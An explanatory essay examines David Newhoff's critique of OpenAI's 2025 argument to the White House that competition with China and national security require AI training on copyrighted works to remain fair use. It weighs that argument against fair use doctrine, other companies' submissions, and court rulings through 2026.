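# David Newhoff on national security, competition with China and fair use for AI training

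## What AI companies asked the White House for in 2025

To train generative AI, companies copy very large amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright, into a dataset. They then use the dataset to adjust a model's internal numbers until it can produce text, images or sound. The companies have often done this without permission, and in American courts they defend it as fair use, the rule that makes some unlicensed uses of protected works lawful. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also made a national security argument to the White House for keeping such training lawful. It said that if Chinese developers could use copyrighted material freely and American developers could not, the United States would lose the race for AI and national security would suffer. David Newhoff, who writes about copyright, answered that argument in a series of blog posts between March and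 July.

Newhoff is a writer and communications consultant, not a lawyer. He took up copyright in late 2011, when friends were sharing memes that said SOPA and PIPA, two anti-piracy bills in Congress, would destroy the internet. He told that story on the library radio show Lost in the Stacks, in the episode *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?*, where he also said that he favours strong copyright and dislikes the label "maximalist". The episode is named after his 2020 book about Napoleon Sarony, the New York photographer whose 1882 portrait of Wilde led the Supreme Court to hold that photographs can have copyright. Newhoff started his blog, The Illusion of More, in 2012. Twelve years and about 1,000 articles later, he restated its premises in *Small-Batch Micro-Blog (100% GAI Free)*: disinformation is toxic to democracy, Big Tech's assault on copyright is a disinformation campaign, and technology should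 serve humans. He has also worked with the Copyright Alliance and CreativeFuture, which campaign for copyright owners, and his own writing is advocacy too.

### Fair use and who decides it

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works and to license others to do so. Fair use limits that right. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976 as section 107, which tells courts to weigh four factors:

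1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use tends to count against the user, and nonprofit educational use in the user's favour. Courts also ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels and songs get stronger protection than factual works, and unpublished works stronger protection than published ones.
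3. The amount and importance of the part used, compared with the whole work. Copying an entire book weighs against fair use, though courts have accepted it where the purpose required it, as when Google scanned millions of books to make them searchable.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. A copy that takes the place of the original in that market does the user's case serious damage.

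After a copyright owner sues, a federal court weighs these factors without a set formula, and a jury may settle disputed facts. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the accused party must raise and prove it. A ruling for one developer on one set of facts does not automatically clear the next developer.

In March 2025, courts had not settled whether training generative AI on copyrighted works was fair use. By Newhoff's count in *Big Tech Tells Trump Admin that Copyright is a Barrier to AI Development*, about thirty lawsuits raised the question, and none of the courts had a direct precedent to follow. In the closest ruling, a month earlier, a federal court in Delaware had rejected the fair use defence of Ross, a company that copied headnotes from the legal database Westlaw to build an AI search product. The companies that wrote to the White House that March therefore had reason to want help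 from outside the courts.

### The call for comments

An executive order that President Trump signed on 23 January 2025 prompted the companies' requests. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It lists national security as one of the policy's three purposes, alongside human flourishing and economic competitiveness, and does not mention copyright.

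The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should contain. The formal notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), came out on 6 February. Anyone could submit a reply of up to fifteen pages until 15 March. The suggested topics included chips, energy, export controls and intellectual property. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 replies in March, and the White House reported over 10,000 when it published them in April, in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025).

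OSTP could use the AI Action Plan to set out a government position on fair use, but it could not decide a lawsuit or amend section 107, which only Congress can do. The plan, published on 23 July 2025, did not address whether training is fair use. Georgetown Law called the omission a surprising snub to the industry.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI sent its comments on 13 March, signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. OpenAI (2025) is fifteen pages long and mostly covers state AI laws, export controls, power and data centres, and the government's own use of AI. Just over a page, headed "Promoting the Freedom to Learn", is about copyright. The document refers to China throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a reasoning model called R1. OpenAI considered R1 no better than several American models, but treated it as proof that the American lead was narrow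 and shrinking.

Set out in steps, the copyright argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers will have unrestricted data. OpenAI saw "little doubt" of this, given the state's support for critical industries, and thought the People's Republic of China (PRC) unlikely to respect other countries' copyright when training AI.
2. American firms without fair use will not have it. OpenAI counted the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute", which leaves its developers dependent on the courts.
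3. Data decides the race. If Chinese developers have full access and American companies lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over."
4. The race is a matter of national security. OpenAI described a contest between "democratic AI" and the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which it said was determined to lead the world by 2030.
5. So training on copyrighted works must stay lawful in the United States.

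The first premise is a forecast. OpenAI offered no evidence about what Chinese laboratories train on, and elsewhere in the document it said more cautiously that the PRC "already likely has access to all the same data". The second premise equates losing fair use with losing the material. A developer that cannot rely on fair use can still buy licences, and much of the reply from Newhoff and others starts from the option of licensing.

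The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. In the same submission, OpenAI listed energy, technical talent and the money to build a chip industry as China's other advantages. It also offered a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, each doubling of resources brings about the same improvement, so a developer that lost part of its resources would fall somewhat behind but could still compete unless the lost part were enormous or irreplaceable. OpenAI added that gains once came mainly from computing power and data in training but could now also come from inference, the computing a model does while it answers. Data is therefore one input among several. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made a stronger claim in its own comments, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*.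 It wrote that access to training data "is now the most important factor in determining global AI ...".

OpenAI's second argument did not depend on competition with China. It wrote that its models learn patterns and linguistic structures from works and are trained not to replicate them, so training creates something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". This is the kind of claim about the first and fourth fair use factors that a court would test on evidence, and Newhoff objected to its appearing in a policy paper at all. OpenAI also argued that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable, especially for newer firms with small budgets. It pointed to the European Union, where developers may mine text and data unless the owner opts out, and to Britain, which was considering a similar scheme.

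### What OpenAI asked the government to do

After a passage in which America loses the race, the requests are mild. OpenAI proposed that the government should:

- shape international discussions of copyright and AI, and work to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms;
- assess how much data American AI firms have, and whether other countries are restricting their access to it;
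- open up more data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor domestic policy debates and ongoing litigation, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

Some press reports described this as a request to "codify" fair use. The submission does not use that word, and fair use has been in the statute since 1976. Congress has never enacted a provision that training as such is fair, and none of the four requests is for one. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described OpenAI as pushing for "a firm declaration" that training is fair use, which also goes beyond the text. These stronger readings are understandable, because OpenAI complained that American law does not clearly protect training by statute, and it would presumably welcome a statute that did. But the summary on its website spoke only of "preserving" the ability of American models to learn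 from copyrighted material, which suggests that OpenAI believes the law is already on its side.

In the last of the four requests, OpenAI, a defendant in several of the pending copyright cases, invited the government to take a side in litigation. The Justice Department can do that by filing a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's nonbinding view on a case to which the government is not a party.

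### Google, Meta and the AI Progress coalition

Google filed on the same day, and news reports tended to treat the two companies' requests as the same. A headline in The Verge, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), described both as asking the government to let them train on content they do not own. That is accurate but incomplete, because the two made different cases. Google's copyright section is a single paragraph, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that covers AI and copyright, observed in *Google stresses importance of fair use in comment to White House* (2025) that it was the shorter of the two.

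In its *Response* to the request for information (2025), Google praised "balanced copyright rules, such as fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions". It argued that such rules let developers train on publicly available copyrighted material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and spare them "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data holders. This argument concerns the cost and delay of licensing, and its strength doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry. Google did write of a "global AI competition" and of a lead that "is not assured", but it named China only in its paragraph on patents, where it was worried about foreign owners of American patents. It recommended that federal policy "preserve access to data for fair learning" and did not ask for a new exception in American law.

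Google's wording is also narrower than OpenAI's, referring to "publicly available" material rather than data "from the widest possible range of sources". It still doesn't address consent, since "publicly available" material can include works that anyone can read online but whose owners object to the copying.

Meta asked the most of President Trump, calling on him to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to Platformer, which had the company's submission. PYMNTS reported the same request in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. An executive order directs federal agencies but does not bind the courts that decide fair use, so its value in a lawsuit would have been mainly persuasive. Meta did invoke competition with China, but the passage Platformer quoted argued against export controls on open models, which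 anyone can download and adapt.

The broadest claim came in a 14 March filing from AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition urged policymakers to "affirm that it is a protected fair use to train on publicly available works" and maintained that training on copyrighted material must count as fair use "as a matter of law". Taken literally, this would give training a blanket exemption from copyright claims, whatever the facts of the case, which is in tension with the coalition's praise for the flexibility of the existing doctrine. As members, Google and OpenAI thus backed a firmer demand than either made alone.

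AI Progress supported the demand with precedents, including the 2015 ruling for Google's book scanning and a 2021 Supreme Court decision that let Google reuse part of Oracle's program code. It mentioned China only once, as "considering more developer-friendly copyright laws", after naming Singapore and Japan as places that had already adopted them. It also asked Congress not to create a statutory licence, under which the law would allow training in return for set payments, or require any disclosure of training data. It argued that the licensing system would have to handle royalties for billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed, and that disclosure would reveal trade secrets to foreign competitors.

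Platformer reported that more than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, had signed an opposing submission to the same call for comments. The signatories asked Trump to leave copyright protections as they were and asked the companies to negotiate licences.

### Newhoff's replies

Newhoff acknowledged that Google had also named copyright as a barrier, but he directed most of his scorn at OpenAI, whose security argument he discussed again in April and July. The July dates come from his Substack archive.

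- March 2025: *Big Tech Tells Trump Admin that Copyright is a Barrier to AI Development* takes OpenAI's copyright section apart passage by passage.
- April 2025: *Copyright and AI in a World of Whiplash Public Policy* sets OpenAI's argument beside testimony that Meta had used "but China will win" to resist regulation.
- 9 July 2025: *Inapt Mixing of National Defense with Copyright Law Raises Broader Questions* answers Rebecca Grant of the Lexington Institute, who had called Hollywood an obstacle to national security.
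- 26 July 2025: *America's AI Action Plan: Strength Through FAFO* responds to the plan three days after its publication.

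## Whether national security has a place in a fair use defence

Newhoff wrote in July 2025 on The Illusion of More that Rebecca Grant's argument about competition with China "has nothing to do with the affirmative defense of fair use". He accepted her account of the military uses of AI for the sake of argument, and he agreed that China is an adversary. But a court weighing fair use examines what one defendant did with particular works, and competition with China is the same whichever developer is sued. Newhoff had made most of this case in March, in *Big Tech Tells Trump Admin that Copyright is a Barrier to AI Development*, where he argued that fair use cannot provide the predictability OpenAI praised, that OpenAI contradicted itself, and that it was really addressing the courts. In July he added that Grant was asking for a blanket exemption.

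### Predictability and the charge of contradiction

OpenAI said that American copyright law, including fair use, gives innovators "a balanced and predictable framework". Newhoff answered that a defence courts assess case by case does not fit that description. This goes too far as a general statement, because a case-by-case rule can give consistent results once courts have decided enough similar cases. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, concluded in 2012 from a statistical study of past rulings that fair use was more predictable than its reputation suggested.

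For AI training, though, there were no similar cases, and the nearest one shows how unsettled the law was. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross in Delaware, decided in 2023 that a jury should resolve most of the issues. In February 2025 he reversed much of that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on many of them without a trial (Levi, Feirman and colleagues, 2025, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*). If one judge could change his mind that much about the same facts, a developer's lawyers could hardly have guaranteed a result.

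Newhoff's point also gives OpenAI an argument, because a company that faces unpredictable law has a reason to ask the government for clearer law. He had already answered this in a January 2024 post, *"Fair Use" is Not a Great Business Plan*. He wrote that founders who built a business on fair use had in effect assumed that lawsuits were coming. If relying on fair use turned out to be a mistake, that was their problem and "not a flaw in copyright law".

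Newhoff's charge of contradiction is weaker. OpenAI claimed that training is fair because its models do not replicate works. Newhoff read this as both denying infringement and excusing it, and objected that without a basis for an infringement claim "there is no rationale for arguing a fair use defense". But the federal rules of civil procedure let a defendant plead inconsistent defences. Against Oracle, Google argued that copyright did not protect the program code it had copied, and that the copying was fair in any case. In 2021 the Supreme Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that copyright did protect the code, and ruled for Google on fair use. Ross likewise argued both that Westlaw's headnotes were not original enough for copyright and that its use of them was fair.

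The wording of the statute also counts against Newhoff. Under section 107, the fair use of a work "is not an infringement of copyright", so a company that calls its training fair use is also saying that it does not infringe. Classifying fair use as an "affirmative defence" puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company doesn't admit infringement by raising it.

Newhoff's objection to OpenAI's attempt to "litigate questions of fact and law" in a policy paper is stronger, because OSTP was not in a position to hear witnesses or examine sales figures.

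### A blanket exemption and the role of Congress

In his reply to Grant, Newhoff called her proposal "a blanket exemption to mass copyright infringement". The description fits the security argument, which doesn't depend on the facts that decide fair use cases. If the need to stay ahead of China excuses copying, it excuses copying novels as well as legal summaries, from pirate sites as well as from purchased books, and for a music generator as well as a tool for intelligence analysts. A court has no principled way to accept that reason from one defendant and reject it from another. Newhoff's phrase is a more accurate description of what the AI Progress coalition requested than of what OpenAI did.

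Newhoff's view that courts should not create such an exemption is consistent with his argument in January 2024 that Congress should not settle the question in authors' favour. At a Senate hearing that month, Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the publisher Condé Nast, suggested that Congress clarify that training on publishers' content is not fair use, and Senator Josh Hawley thought this reasonable. Newhoff disagreed, though he sided with the publishers on almost everything else. He wrote that a flat rule against training would be "preemptively unjust" to a developer whose facts favoured fair use, and that neither side should ask Congress to amend section 107. If the courts ruled for OpenAI against *The New York Times*, he expected copyright owners to seek a new section of the Copyright Act to address the particular harm. By the same reasoning, AI companies could seek a new section of their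 own, but they would then have to defend it openly as an exemption.

American law already provides for copying on the government's behalf. Under section 1498 of the federal judicial code, when a contractor uses a copyrighted work for the government and with its consent, the owner cannot sue the contractor but can sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". Congress has thus allowed for public need without making the use free. The provision covers work for the government, not a company's whole commercial business.

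Newhoff wrote that a rational petition to Congress would leave fair use alone, so "we must assume that this message", from OpenAI, "is aimed at the courts". He hardly needed to infer this, since OpenAI had openly asked the government to weigh in on litigation. He supposed that the company hoped either that someone in the administration would repeat the phrase "national security" or that judges would become reluctant to rule against AI developers. The first happened in September 2026, in a Justice Department statement of interest. The second depends on whether fair use allows judges to consider national security.

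### Room for public benefit

The law leaves some room for national security in a fair use defence. Under Section 107, the factors a court considers "shall include" the four listed, which allows for others. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court also treated public benefit as part of the inquiry into market harm. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, so that programmers who knew Java could write software for Android phones. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that courts must take into account "the public benefits the copying will likely produce" and compare them with the money the owner is likely to lose. A developer could argue that American leadership in AI is such a benefit. Newhoff's statement that the subject has "nothing to do" with fair use is therefore too absolute.

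But the opening is narrow. Breyer's leading example of a relevant benefit was the creative production of new expression, which is copyright's own purpose and far removed from military advantage. The code that Google copied was functional, which put it further from the core of copyright than a novel or a song. The test also concerns the benefits of the copying in dispute. If a developer could have bought a licence, only the benefit added by unlicensed copying counts, and a defendant would have to show that the country would have lost its lead if the developer had paid for the works or done without them. Newhoff made a related objection in March, that AI "is not one product" and that tools for the intelligence services do not depend on generative models built to produce artificial creative works. This is more convincing for an image or music generator than for a general-purpose language model,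 which can both write fiction and summarise intelligence reports.

*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) points the other way. *The Nation*, a political magazine, had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed an article quoting some 300 words of them, chiefly on his pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time*, which had paid for the right to run the first excerpt, then cancelled its agreement. *The Nation* relied on the subject's great importance to American voters. The Supreme Court refused to create a "public figure exception to copyright", reasoning that it would be contrary to the scheme of copyright to give "lesser rights in those works that are of greatest importance to the public."

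OpenAI similarly argues that the works are too important to the country for their owners to withhold. A court could distinguish the two cases, because *The Nation* took the most newsworthy passages of one unpublished book and displaced a sale that had already been agreed, while a developer copies millions of published works and may displace no identifiable sale of any one of them. The court would still have to explain why the importance of a use should count for more in 2026 than it did for *The Nation*.

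### Sag's case against adverse rulings

Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, sent OSTP a better argument than OpenAI's, one that does not depend on Chinese developers being the ones who benefit. He wrote that courts have long allowed copying that makes no use of a work's expression, such as for reverse engineering, plagiarism detection and library search, and that training "would usually qualify" on the same principle. He thought the plaintiffs should lose their broadest claims but might win.

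If they won, Sag expected training to move abroad. Singapore, Israel and Japan permit much of it, and a trained model is easy to transport. He maintained that a model mostly holds general patterns rather than the works themselves, so it is legally neither a copy nor a derivative work of them. A company could therefore train in Japan and serve American customers from there, or bring the finished model home. American authors would gain little and the United States would lose an industry. Newhoff had accused OpenAI of asking America to emulate the PRC, but that accusation does not apply to Sag, who mainly compares the United States with democracies that have chosen different rules.

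Much here depends on whether a model contains copies of its training material, and courts have disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained outside Britain, was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Sag's argument depends on that result. The same month, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. An American court that took the Munich view could stop a developer from importing its model.

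Even if Sag is right about the law, his argument supports a claim about industrial policy better than one about security. If training moved abroad, American firms would still own the models and American agencies could still use them. The United States would lose the jobs, data centres and legal control that come with training at home. Those losses matter to a government, but they are not the end of the race that OpenAI predicted.

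Sag also argued that licensing cannot replace fair use at the scale of the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Assuming a generous 50 pages a day and 4,000 words a page, he calculated that *The New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to print that much. The calculation shows that no single publisher could supply a frontier model, but it leaves open whether thousands of owners could do so through collective licences, and how much worse a model would be without the owners who refused. Sag noted that developers already pay for high-quality material behind paywalls, and he gave licensing a "niche but crucial role".

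Sag and Newhoff agree that an exemption for AI training would have to come from Congress, though Newhoff opposes one. Sag wrote that if the courts rejected fair use, the government would need legislation, and he saw "no way this could be done through agency rulemaking or executive action". In that case, he would have Congress restore the principle that training is typically fair use, or create a specific exemption.

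### What the courts have held

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought, but not its permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies. That part of the case later settled. When the authors suing Anthropic complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

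In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model can produce competing works much faster and in much greater volume than they could. He expected that flooding the market in this way would often defeat a fair use defence. He still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors who sued had barely made this argument and had offered no useful evidence for it. He limited his decision to those authors and wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

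Chhabria also addressed the claim that the public would suffer if developers lost. He called the suggestion that adverse rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it, and that if they needed the works as badly as they said, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders". He made this remark in a case that Meta won, and it was more a business forecast than a finding of fact. It answers OpenAI's most dramatic claim, that without fair use the race is over, but not a more modest version, in which American firms keep going while paying for what their Chinese competitors take free. How much that would matter depends on the price of licences, and Chhabria had no evidence before him on how paying for them would affect competition with China.

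Newhoff cited *Kadrey* against Grant within two weeks, writing that she overstated both June decisions and that Chhabria had predicted that many other developers would lose. He was right about Chhabria, but he did not mention that both judges had found training transformative, or that Alsup had rejected the theory of market harm on which Chhabria's prediction rested. Someone who read only his post would think the two rulings had gone worse for the industry than they did.

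On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, called it the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. According to the court's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), contractors for Ross wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions, graded by how well they answered it. They took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short editorial summaries that Thomson Reuters attaches to court decisions. Ross then used the memos to teach its search engine which passages answer which questions. Judge Bibas had found that Ross infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

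Ross told the appeals court that Thomson Reuters wanted to suppress an innovative technology. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves answered that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose" to compete directly with Westlaw. The court therefore held that the use was not fair.

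During the appeal, in March 2026, Ross pointed the judges to arguments in a separate case involving Anthropic that it said supported a connection between AI training and national security, Law360 reported. Ross later cited the Justice Department's statement as well, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross still lost, which is encouraging for Newhoff's position, but a defunct legal search company was a poor test of it. Nobody could plausibly claim that competition with China depended on Westlaw's headnotes, and a maker of frontier models would have a stronger national security argument.

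The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, and most of the large suits against AI companies are in New York and California. Ross's product, unlike the ones in those suits, did not generate text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the argument that it also used less creative material and competed more directly with its source than the models of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

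Advocates took their usual sides. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, with which Newhoff has worked. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use and argued that the judges had misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

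The three rulings support Newhoff's description of fair use as dependent on the facts of each case. The judges reached different results for a search engine that competed with its source, for books Anthropic had bought and for books it had pirated. The two judges in San Francisco also disagreed about what counts as market harm.

His forecasts about individual cases have been less accurate or remain open. In January 2024 he called the book authors' suits the "real nail-biter cases", because the authors had less proof than *The New York Times* that a model reproduced their work. The authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lost on training, but Meta won because evidence of market harm was missing, not because of doubt about whether it had copied the books. Newhoff also doubted that OpenAI would win on fair use against the *Times*, and in February 2025 he predicted an easy win for the news publishers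 suing Cohere, an AI developer, over copied articles. He based the Cohere prediction partly on Judge Bibas's ruling against Ross. The appeal has made that ruling a firmer basis for the prediction, but the publishers also allege that Cohere shows its customers the full text of their articles, a different kind of copying from Ross's that is easier to condemn.

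## Whether the race with China requires authors' unpaid work

Even if judges give the national security argument little weight in a fair use case, Congress and the White House can act on it, so it matters whether it is true. Newhoff doubted that American security depends on training AI with unlicensed creative works. He argued that security agencies need a different kind of AI and that authors should not have to subsidise private companies. He also argued that Meta had already used the Chinese threat to resist regulation, and that ignoring authors' rights would make the United States more like China.

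### Whether military AI depends on creative works

Newhoff wrote on The Illusion of More in March 2025 that AI "is not one product". His point holds for many military systems, since software that identifies vehicles in sensor data does not need to be trained on novels. Rebecca Grant's own examples, in her Lexington Institute article *AI, Fair Use and the Arsenal of Democracy*, support him. They include an Army programme for battlefield sensors, the tracking of Russia's shadow fleet, a shipbuilder's use of AI to deliver Navy ships faster, and an Air Force war game in which AI tools tripled the number of valid solutions to battle problems. Grant does not say that any of these systems runs on a model trained on books.

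But the armed forces also buy general-purpose language models. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that initially offered staff Google's Gemini. These companies train their models on very broad collections of text, and all four are defendants in a suit by the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers, according to Cailian Press's *大模型“吃”了全网的语料 “合理使用”与侵权的边界如何划清？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI and copyright.

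Newhoff himself supplied a counterexample in April 2025, when he repeated on The Illusion of More Senate testimony that China had used Llama, Meta's open model, for "AI weapons". "Weapons" is probably too strong. Reuters had reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. But ChatBIT is still a security product, and Newhoff complained in the same post that Meta had used pirate libraries for the Llama family of models.

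So the distinction between products doesn't hold for language models. But that doesn't show that the novels in a model's training data improve its military work, or that a developer could not have licensed them. Grant's evidence is that earlier chatbots learned from a large body of "high-quality data", but she doesn't separate fiction from the rest of that data. Comparing two otherwise identical models on intelligence tasks, one trained with the disputed books and one without, would help settle the matter, but neither she nor OpenAI offered such a comparison.

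### Grant's industrial argument and the cost to authors

Grant's argument is mainly about the strength of the AI industry, so it does not depend on novels contributing to any particular weapon. She writes that the government paid for much of the research behind new aircraft, missiles and satellites during the Cold War, whereas private companies lead in AI. She cites American private investment of over $109 billion in 2024, up from about $20 billion in 2018, and plans by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest $325 billion in 2025. The government cannot replace that money, so the military depends on what the companies build. Grant concludes that AI companies must be able to keep training on the best data, including fiction, and she welcomed the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings for that reason.

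Her closing request is milder than Newhoff suggests. She asks that national security have "a voice" in AI laws and never uses the words "blanket exemption". But she misdescribes *Kadrey* as a case about purchased books, when Meta had downloaded them from pirate libraries. She also says the United States has about ten times China's computing capacity and export controls that restrict China's supply of advanced chips. Such large advantages make it harder to believe that the price of books would decide the race.

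Newhoff replied in July on The Illusion of More that defence contractors receive billions in public money and use it to pay for materials and labour. Under Grant's approach, he wrote, authors would "subsidize all AI applications", including commercial ones, because some of them have military uses. He thought a traditional conservative might say this "looks a lot like Communism". The comparison is a jibe, but his point about who pays is serious. Taxes spread the cost of defence over the whole public, whereas letting companies train AI on authors' work for free would put part of that cost on one profession while the companies kept the profits.

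The best reply is that unpaid use is a "subsidy" only if authors have a right to payment. A critic who quotes a novel in a review owes the novelist nothing, and nobody calls that a subsidy. If training is fair use on the ordinary four factors, AI companies owe authors nothing either. Newhoff's argument therefore cannot show that training is unfair. It is effective against Grant's additional argument from military need, because need is a reason for the government to have something but not a reason for it to be free, and the Pentagon pays for the fuel it needs.

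Congress followed the same principle in section 1498, which makes the government, not its contractor, liable for copying done on the government's behalf. The copyright owner cannot stop the work but can sue the government for damages. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, the owner has three years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and damages include at least the statutory minimum, ordinarily $750 a work. The agency may also settle before a suit begins. If the owner instead sues the contractor in an ordinary federal trial court, the contractor gets "outright dismissal", according to the law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026).

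Frank Gaylord, for example, sculpted the soldiers of the Korean War Veterans Memorial in Washington, and the Postal Service put a photograph of them on a stamp without his permission. He sued under section 1498. The government pleaded fair use, as any private defendant could, and would have owed him nothing if that defence had succeeded. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected it, and Gaylord eventually won about $685,000.

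A company that trains a model for the public and later sells it to the Pentagon did the copying for itself, so section 1498 does not protect it. But the government could commission a military model and authorise the copying, and taxpayers would pay any compensation. That would meet the military need Grant describes, though not her wider aim of keeping the commercial industry ahead.

The large companies could probably afford to pay a lot. Cailian Press mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and reports that Apple plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars paying news publishers when its assistant Siri uses their content. Anthropic's payment equals about 0.5 per cent of the investment Grant says the four technology companies planned for 2025. But it is an imperfect guide to the price of licences, because Anthropic was settling claims over pirated books and gained no licence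 for future training. A developer would also have to pay for journalism, music, images and everything else it used. Smaller developers would find these costs harder to afford.

### "China will win" as a lobbying argument

Newhoff's April 2025 post drew on the testimony of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta. On 9 April she told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and built censorship tools for them. She also said that Meta was quick to warn against any measure that might hurt it, "because you'll let China win", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reported that the company called her claims false. Newhoff considered her account reason enough to doubt OpenAI when it made the same argument about copyright.

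Newhoff overstated how much Wynn-Williams said about the theme when he wrote that she returned to it throughout her testimony. She made the remark late in the hearing, in answer to Senator Amy Klobuchar. She had also left Facebook in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, so she had no inside knowledge of how Meta lobbied on generative AI.

Klobuchar's own story is better evidence. She and Senator Chuck Grassley had sponsored a bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, for instance by placing them at the top of search results. Opponents told her that the bill would let China dominate, and one senator said that national security officials thought so too. Klobuchar had already asked the heads of the FBI and the CIA, among others. They did not endorse the bill but told her it would not harm American security against China. Newhoff cited this exchange but gave the Kids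 Online Safety Act, a different bill, as his example.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, had already called OpenAI's warnings about DeepSeek an "increasingly tiresome trope" that followed earlier campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. The group also found it hypocritical that OpenAI praised free markets while asking governments to ban Chinese models.

All this is a good reason not to take a company's word that a rule would let China win, but it does not show that the claim about copyright is false. A ban on self-preferencing does not affect a developer's training data, and Klobuchar had not asked the security officials about copyright. Newhoff also quoted Wynn-Williams's theory that a strong Chinese rival helps Meta, because Meta can then present Llama as the American open model. That motive fits OpenAI less well, since its leading models were closed.

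Her testimony raises another problem for the security argument that Newhoff did not pursue. Anyone, including Chinese developers, can download Llama and benefit from whatever books Meta used to train it. Wynn-Williams said that Llama helped power DeepSeek. DeepSeek did build some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, but not R1 itself. If American companies train on books for free and then give the models away, using the books does not secure an American lead.

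### What Chinese law says about training

As of late 2026, Chinese law does not guarantee developers the unrestricted data that OpenAI's first premise assumed they would have. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to use lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property when they train models. China's copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining, which makes training on protected works "legally riskier", according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

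On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance for judges on AI disputes. The guidance leaves open whether training on copyrighted works infringes copyright (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). Li Jian, who heads the court division that presented the intellectual property rules, said that opinions on the issue had differed widely and that understanding of it needed to deepen (Meng, *最高法发布重要《意见》*, 2026).

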